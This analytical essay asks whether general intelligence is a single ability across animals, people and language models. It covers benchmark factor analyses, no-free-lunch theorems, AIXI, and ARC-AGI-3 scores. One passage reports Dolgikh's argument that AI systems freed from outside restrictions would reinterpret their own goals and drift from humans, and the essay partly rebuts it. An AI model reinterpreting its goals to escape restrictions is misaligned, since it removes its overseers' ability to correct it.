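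However, the great apes are close relatives, so they count as only one independent case. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, also cautions that correlations across species may have spurious causes and need support from differences between individuals of the same species. *A Modular Mind?* looked for a general factor across and within species together, using scores from 99 individual animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks, and found neither. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species with similar general ability may differ mostly in their specialities.

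Other biologists object to the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which one can't infer what the cognitive traits are or how they evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also question the ranking of species by cognitive ability. Thomson's example shows that they are right that correlations alone can't establish a general ability. The training experiments with mice partly answer the objection, but the factor between species has no comparable experimental support because researchers can't train a whole species.

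Even if mice do have a *g*, it might work differently than it does in people. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* describes a proposal that animals' scores depend more on learning by association, whereas people are more likely to look for rules. Abilities would then vary together in similar ways in mice and people, but through different mechanisms.

### Factor analyses of language models

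The same methods work on AI systems if we treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. In the best-known early study, from 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores across 12 benchmarks. They described this factor as achievement, not intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems.

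*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmarks into broad abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Below the general factor, they were left with a single group that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. These results count against a close likeness between language models and people.

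A smaller study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023 found three factors among 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement as a sign that the tests were not varied enough, and suggests that AI may need different tests from people, as children need different tests from adults.

Most later analyses also found one large factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one in scores from the Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in a wider selection of models, and Krakauer found one in major releases by the leading developers. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found one.

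| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor with 66% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component with about half |
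| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average correlation of 0.64, but signs of five factors |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the number of tests and the methods differ. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores more alike. But the correlations are clearly high. In a separate comparison of about 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

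### What size and date can explain

We should expect a large general factor when some of the models tested are much bigger and newer than others. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a model's score on each of three tests is the sum of its size, on some suitable scale, and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. If the variance of size in the sample is *s*², the correlation between any two tests is *s*²/(*s*² + 1).

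| Variance of size in the sample | Correlation between tests | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 87% |

The models work the same way in all three rows, and only the choice of models has changed. They might even use a different mechanism for each test, as long as every mechanism improves with size. Burkart and colleagues warn of the same effect in animals, where a sample that runs from great apes to lemurs will show a larger factor than a sample of close relatives.

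Two of the analyses tried to remove this influence. Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of weights, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time for each benchmark, and the first component fell from 90% to 77%. So neither size nor date accounts for the whole factor. But the number of weights doesn't measure the amount or quality of a model's training data, and a release date is only a rough guide to the computing power used to train a model. The remaining correlation might come from a general ability, or from other differences in training that improve performance on every task.

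Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On the same five tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. Each group had only seven models, so the difference may not mean much. For still later models he reports 64%, based on four models and four tests, and presents this figure as descriptive only.

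Krakauer also argues that, beneath the general factor, getting better at one kind of task takes away from performance on another. After he removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between what remained were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this negative correlation probably follows from arithmetic. When a component weights all the tests about equally, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below it on others. For *k* tests whose remainders vary equally, the average correlation must then be −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions at 0.59, and school arithmetic with writing code at 0.53.

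### One ability or many improvements at once?

Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo, which could beat any person at Go but do nothing else, fit the contingent situation. Early language models looked more like the deep one, because training on ordinary web text made them better at many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

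Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent view in its second component, which is just large enough to distinguish from noise. Models that score highly on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this as the pattern of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had put particular effort into coding agents, and the benefit apparently did not extend to everything else.

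AI developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores, which may make scores on different tests rise together. Nothing quite like this happens with people, because nobody designs children to do better on tests than the previous generation. Krakauer adds that the models' overlapping training data may also make their scores rise together. The *g* factor among people summarises differences between individuals of one species with much the same kind of brain, while the factor among models summarises differences in money, data, design and date. Both factors can be large and predict performance on a new test without having anything else in common.

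Comparing the two factors would require giving the same varied tests to many people and many models, and checking whether the same tests depend most on the general factor in both groups. Even if they matched perfectly, Thomson's or van der Maas's explanation could still be true of either group. Training experiments like the ones with mice would reveal more. Researchers could train a model on one narrow skill and measure whether it improves at seemingly unrelated ones. Epoch AI suggests the easier test of finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and seeing whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. But people outside the companies don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual.

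## Is there one best form of general intelligence?

Mathematics may be able to show whether there is one best form of general intelligence, even though test scores can't show whether people, animals and AI systems share one general ability. If a best form exists, evolution and AI training would both tend to approach it whenever they rewarded general ability for long enough, and capable systems would end up alike. If the best design depends on the task, or several very different designs are equally good, there is no single form to approach.

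### When every rule is right half the time

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several results known as the "no free lunch" theorems. In a very small version, a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and has to predict the third. It can use any rule, such as repeating the second bit, flipping it, or always answering 1.

| First two bits | Possible third bits | "Repeat" predicts | "Opposite" predicts | "Always 1" predicts |
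|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strings predicted correctly | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Each opening pair begins two of the eight strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. A rule's prediction after that pair is therefore right for one string and wrong for the other. Each of the 16 possible rules is right for exactly four strings.

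*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a fuller version in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the porridge will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Researchers normally test several methods on held-back data and keep the one that does best, but by his count keeping the one that does worst would work equally well on average.

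This conclusion depends on treating all eight strings as equally likely. Each bit is then like a fair coin toss, and even a million past bits would not help predict the next one. If 000 and 111 instead each turn up 30% of the time and the other six strings share the remaining 40% equally, "repeat" is right 73% of the time, "always 1" 50% and "opposite" 27%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify assuming the uniform case, since this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that he never did.

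A related theorem covers search, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods are equal on average only if every landscape in the set is equally likely and shuffling the heights among the places always gives another landscape in the set. Real hills don't meet this condition because neighbouring places have similar heights, so a climber who keeps going up will usually do better than one who jumps about at random.

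A weaker result holds without the uniform assumption. Any fixed method of drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe prediction problems, studied by Gordon Belot, in which every method has an alternative that succeeds in all the same cases and some others. Methods for these problems can keep improving, but none is the best. So no method is best in every conceivable world, though one might still be best in ours.

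### Is the real world simple enough for one learner?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle many of them. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. Most random strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Among strings of any given length, at most about two in a million have a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string. Real datasets usually compress by far more than 20 bits.

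To test whether one learner could use such structure in very different subjects, the researchers rearranged tables of data about airline delays, clicks on advertisements and other subjects into images, then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The tables had no spatial layout, but the networks still found enough pattern to compress the correct labels well. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even when they were untrained and their weights were random.

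This is a good answer to the claim that every problem needs its own specialised learner. The history of AI supports it too, since one network design, the transformer, has replaced many specialised methods for text, images and sound. But this evidence shows only that one design can do well at many tasks. Other designs might do equally well. The datasets also come from people, who tend to collect data when they expect to find a pattern. Finally, the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and the choice of language matters a great deal.

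### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn the idea of general intelligence into a single number. Their definition in words is close to the one used here, and in symbols it is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(*π*) | The universal intelligence of the agent |
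| *π* | The agent, described by the actions it takes after each possible history |
| *μ* | An environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| *E* | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(*μ*) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", a computer that can run any program |

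The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter give the example of IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess superbly but could do nothing in simpler environments. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess adds little to its score. A very basic learner that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher.

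The formula also identifies an ideal agent, AIXI, which Hutter had already described. AIXI considers every environment in *E* that fits what it has observed so far, gives each the weight from the formula, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out these calculations exactly. But if the formula were the right measure, AIXI would be the one best form of intelligence, and every real intelligence would be a better or worse approximation to it.

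That form might not be the best one to have on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to travel in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. An agent that starts with such knowledge does better on Earth, though worse in other environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations) to justify the weights given to those environments.

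### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The most damaging criticism came partly from Hutter himself. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking.

Legg and Hutter noted that changing the machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference hardly matters for a very long string, but in the intelligence formula, 30 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a billion.

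Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. Suppose the policy is to do nothing, and AIXI initially gives this environment 99% of the weight. Doing nothing provides no evidence against this environment, which looks normal until AIXI acts. AIXI's expected reward from acting is at most 1% of the maximum, so it keeps doing nothing whenever it expects more than that from doing nothing. It therefore never discovers that acting wouldn't end its rewards.

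An agent that only makes predictions would recover from such bad starting assumptions, because it sees the right answer after each guess, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI with these assumptions can get almost the lowest possible score. For any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is also some reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score.

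Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, so we can't dismiss these machines as contrived and rely on a natural one to give a sensible ranking. Requiring short translations between machines doesn't help much either. In the example with 99% of the weight, imitating the ordinary machine on the strange one takes only about seven extra bits, and translating the other way takes few if the policy is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

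This defeats the claim that mathematics alone picks out one best agent. It is less of a problem for the claim that evolution and engineering converge in practice, because the world determines their tasks and neither needs a neutral reference machine. Birds and delivery robots both have to deal with solid objects and gravity, so some environments matter to both, whichever reference machine a mathematician might choose. But a bat and a trading program each face many tasks that the other never meets, and the best agent for one set of tasks needn't be the best for the other.

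Even with a fixed reference machine, the formula would leave open most of the question of how alike minds must be. It scores only what an agent does. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's first actions in a long enough table, which is a completely different mechanism. The formula also doesn't favour any particular goals, because each environment sets its own rewards.

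### Minds in many dimensions

Sloman, who wrote of "the space of possible minds", expected gaps between different sorts of mind. He thought researchers should compare designs and work out what each difference makes possible. A program that can change its own goals differs in kind from one that can't. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which form of intelligence is best without saying what it has to do.

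The writer Kevin Kelly applies a similar idea to AI in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and argues that no scientific measure puts them in a single order. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that human intelligence occupies a corner of the space of possible minds. He also expects trade-offs to prevent any one mind from being best in every dimension.

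Trade-offs limit what a system can do with fixed resources. If a squirrel's brain used more tissue for social life, it might have less for remembering acorns. But a larger system can improve at both, so the trade-off doesn't prevent one mind from exceeding another in every dimension. Kelly also lists about two dozen imagined minds, including one that is good at solving general problems but has no self-awareness. The list helps readers question their assumptions about minds, but describing a mind doesn't show that anyone could build it or that it could evolve.

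Kelly's argument about materials is better. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited memory and time, but real computers have neither. A procedure that runs quickly in a brain may be too slow to be useful on a chip, and vice versa, so machines should tend to use different procedures. He goes further and claims that only tissue very like ours could produce very human-like thought. That doesn't follow, because a fast enough chip could imitate the brain's procedure inefficiently and still finish on time.

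Dolgikh gives a different argument against convergence on a single form of intelligence. He argues that similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar internal functions, and that nobody has given a good reason why a new intelligence must develop towards the human kind. He adds that AI systems free to evolve would adapt best with few outside restrictions, because a restriction can only remove options. They might then reinterpret their own goals, and because they change much faster than people do, they would become increasingly different from us.

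The first part of this argument is sound, and it places the burden of proof on anyone who says that convergence is necessary. The prediction of ever-growing distance is weaker. If general intelligence had one best form, a fast-changing machine could move away from biological intelligence for a while and reach that form first, but biological intelligence could still get there later. Restrictions also don't reduce the best possible result if they remove only bad options.

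### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer clearer terms for the comparison, calling an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same underlying mechanisms. Their definition of general intelligence is close to the one used here, though they stress that a system can be more or less general.

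A strange intelligence has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that would surprise people. It might combine superhuman ability in one field with poor performance in another, or produce brilliant work containing an error that hardly any person would make. Strangeness is a matter of degree, and dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have yet met, because even octopuses, unlike AI, have to find food and mates.

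They also argue that no neutral method could combine all these abilities into one score. Suppose system A scores 90 for navigation and 40 for proving theorems, while system B scores 50 and 80. Both average 65. If we split theorem proving into algebra and geometry, and each system scores the same on both, B wins by 70 to about 57. If we instead split navigation into indoor and outdoor in the same way, A wins by about 73 to 60. The ranking depends on how we divide the tasks, and neither division is obviously wrong.

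This is much the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine, but some comparisons are still meaningful. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher under any weighting that counts all the tasks. A person can also do so many more things than a chess program that the person would rank as more general on nearly any sensible list of tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this. But we lose a complete ranking, because there may be no fact about which of two broadly capable systems with different strengths is more intelligent overall.

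### Can different abilities share a common core?

Having many dimensions of ability doesn't rule out a common core of mechanisms. Kelly compares future minds to aeroplanes, whose propellers and fixed wings exist nowhere in nature. But an aeroplane's wing and a gliding bird's wing both produce lift by pushing air downwards. Flying machines can differ in speed, range and how they take off and still depend on the same physical principle.

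Something similar could be true of learning. Imagine two learners that predict a string of bits and consider two hypotheses. Under one, each bit has an 80% chance of repeating the last, and under the other, it has an 80% chance of changing. The first learner starts out thinking the repeating hypothesis 16 times as likely as the changing one, and the second learner starts out with the opposite odds. Both use Bayes's rule, which says how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Each change they observe makes the changing hypothesis four times as likely relative to the repeating one. After two changes in a row, the first learner considers the hypotheses equally likely, and after three it favours the changing hypothesis by four to one.

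These learners follow the same procedure and differ only in their starting assumptions. On short strings, they have opposite strengths and weaknesses, so someone who saw only a few test scores might conclude that they work in entirely different ways. With enough data, their predictions will agree. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly distinguish a general learning method from the assumptions a user gives it for a particular problem. The no free lunch theorems show that some assumptions are always necessary, but the same method can work with many different sets of them.

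The example shows that a common core is possible, but not that all general intelligences have one. A learner might only approximate Bayes's rule, and several approximations might be equally practical. A strong *g* factor wouldn't prove that there is a common core, because separate abilities can also produce a strong *g* factor. A long list of shared constraints wouldn't prove it either, because very different designs can satisfy the same constraints. The evidence has to come from how systems learn and compute.

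### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, had already said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that human intelligence is "quite specialized". He now called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion" (Fast Company, 2025). He argued that we overlook the problems we are unable to think of.

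Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reports. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes the reply in more detail. Hassabis and Elon Musk accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. In their view, the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the resources they have.

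A simple count supports them on this point. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts may need a table with 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁸, which is roughly a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain, even on a high estimate. But no machine could learn every such rule either. Nearly all of these rules are as patternless as the random strings in the no free lunch theorem, so failing to learn them is not a sign of specialisation in any interesting sense.

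Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of making nearly every computer general, because with unlimited time and memory even a cheap laptop could run a program that learned anything a person can. People mostly want to know how many different things a system can learn with realistic resources, which is a standard between the two extremes. Humans do very well by that standard compared with other animals, so it is reasonable to call them general, as Hassabis does, even though LeCun is right that they aren't universal.

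Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can beat him. The example shows that people are specialised in what they find easy. But general intelligence requires only the ability to do many things reasonably well, without necessarily being the best at any of them.

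They then argue that specialists will win. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and competition in nature and in markets favours whatever fits its niche best. This would lead to many forms of intelligence instead of one. However, the energy argument assumes that each task needs a separate share. Suppose a system has 100 units to spend on ten tasks. If nothing it learns for one task helps with another, it can spend only 10 on each. If it spends 60 on knowledge that helps with all ten, such as how objects move, and 4 on each task, every task benefits from 64. A specialist that spends all 100 on one task still wins at that task, but ten such specialists need ten times the energy.

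Goldfeder and colleagues seem to accept the value of shared knowledge. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and also do useful things they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they recommend that it acquire general knowledge and a world model first. Such a system would be general in the sense used here. They object mainly to defining generality by human abilities, and that objection leaves open whether all good learners would work alike.

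### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something close to this kind of adaptability. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. A system's score depends on how much it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

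The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reported a score of 0.50% for the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6. The large gap between people and machines seemed to support the idea that machines lack a basic ability that people have. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects every developer's models to the games in the same way.

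So the gap in March was weak evidence about what machines could ever do. A month earlier, Chilson and Schwitzgebel had warned against treating a strange failure on one kind of task as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, and against inferring broad ability from one good result. The foundation itself said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

The human score of 100% doesn't settle the argument between LeCun and Hassabis either, because the benchmark contains only games that people can solve. To find out what people are unable to learn, researchers would need games that are easy for some other learner and nearly impossible for us, perhaps because the rules depend on twenty things at once.

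The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a second harness, and it scored 99.9%. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it has available while it works. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time. The model went from making many mistakes to making almost none when the software around it handled its record of the game differently. Part of the mechanism behind the higher score therefore lies outside the network, in software with no obvious equivalent in a human player, who can remember the last few moves without it.

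Even on the standard harness, a closing gap shows only that abilities have become more alike. Suppose a game contains a key and a locked door. A person may try the key immediately because keys open doors in everyday life. One AI system might do the same because it learned about keys from human text. Another might try a few actions, write a small program that reproduces their effects, and use it to search for a way to win. All three could finish in the same number of moves. They would all have information about what opens the door, as we would expect from the theorem on world models, but they would have obtained and used it differently.

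Researchers could tell them apart by changing the game. If they replaced the key with a blue square and the door with a green one but kept the rules, the person and the first system would probably slow down, while the second system might be unaffected. They could also make the key lock the door instead of opening it, and see which players kept trying to open the door with it. If the players wasted similar moves across many such changes, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores.
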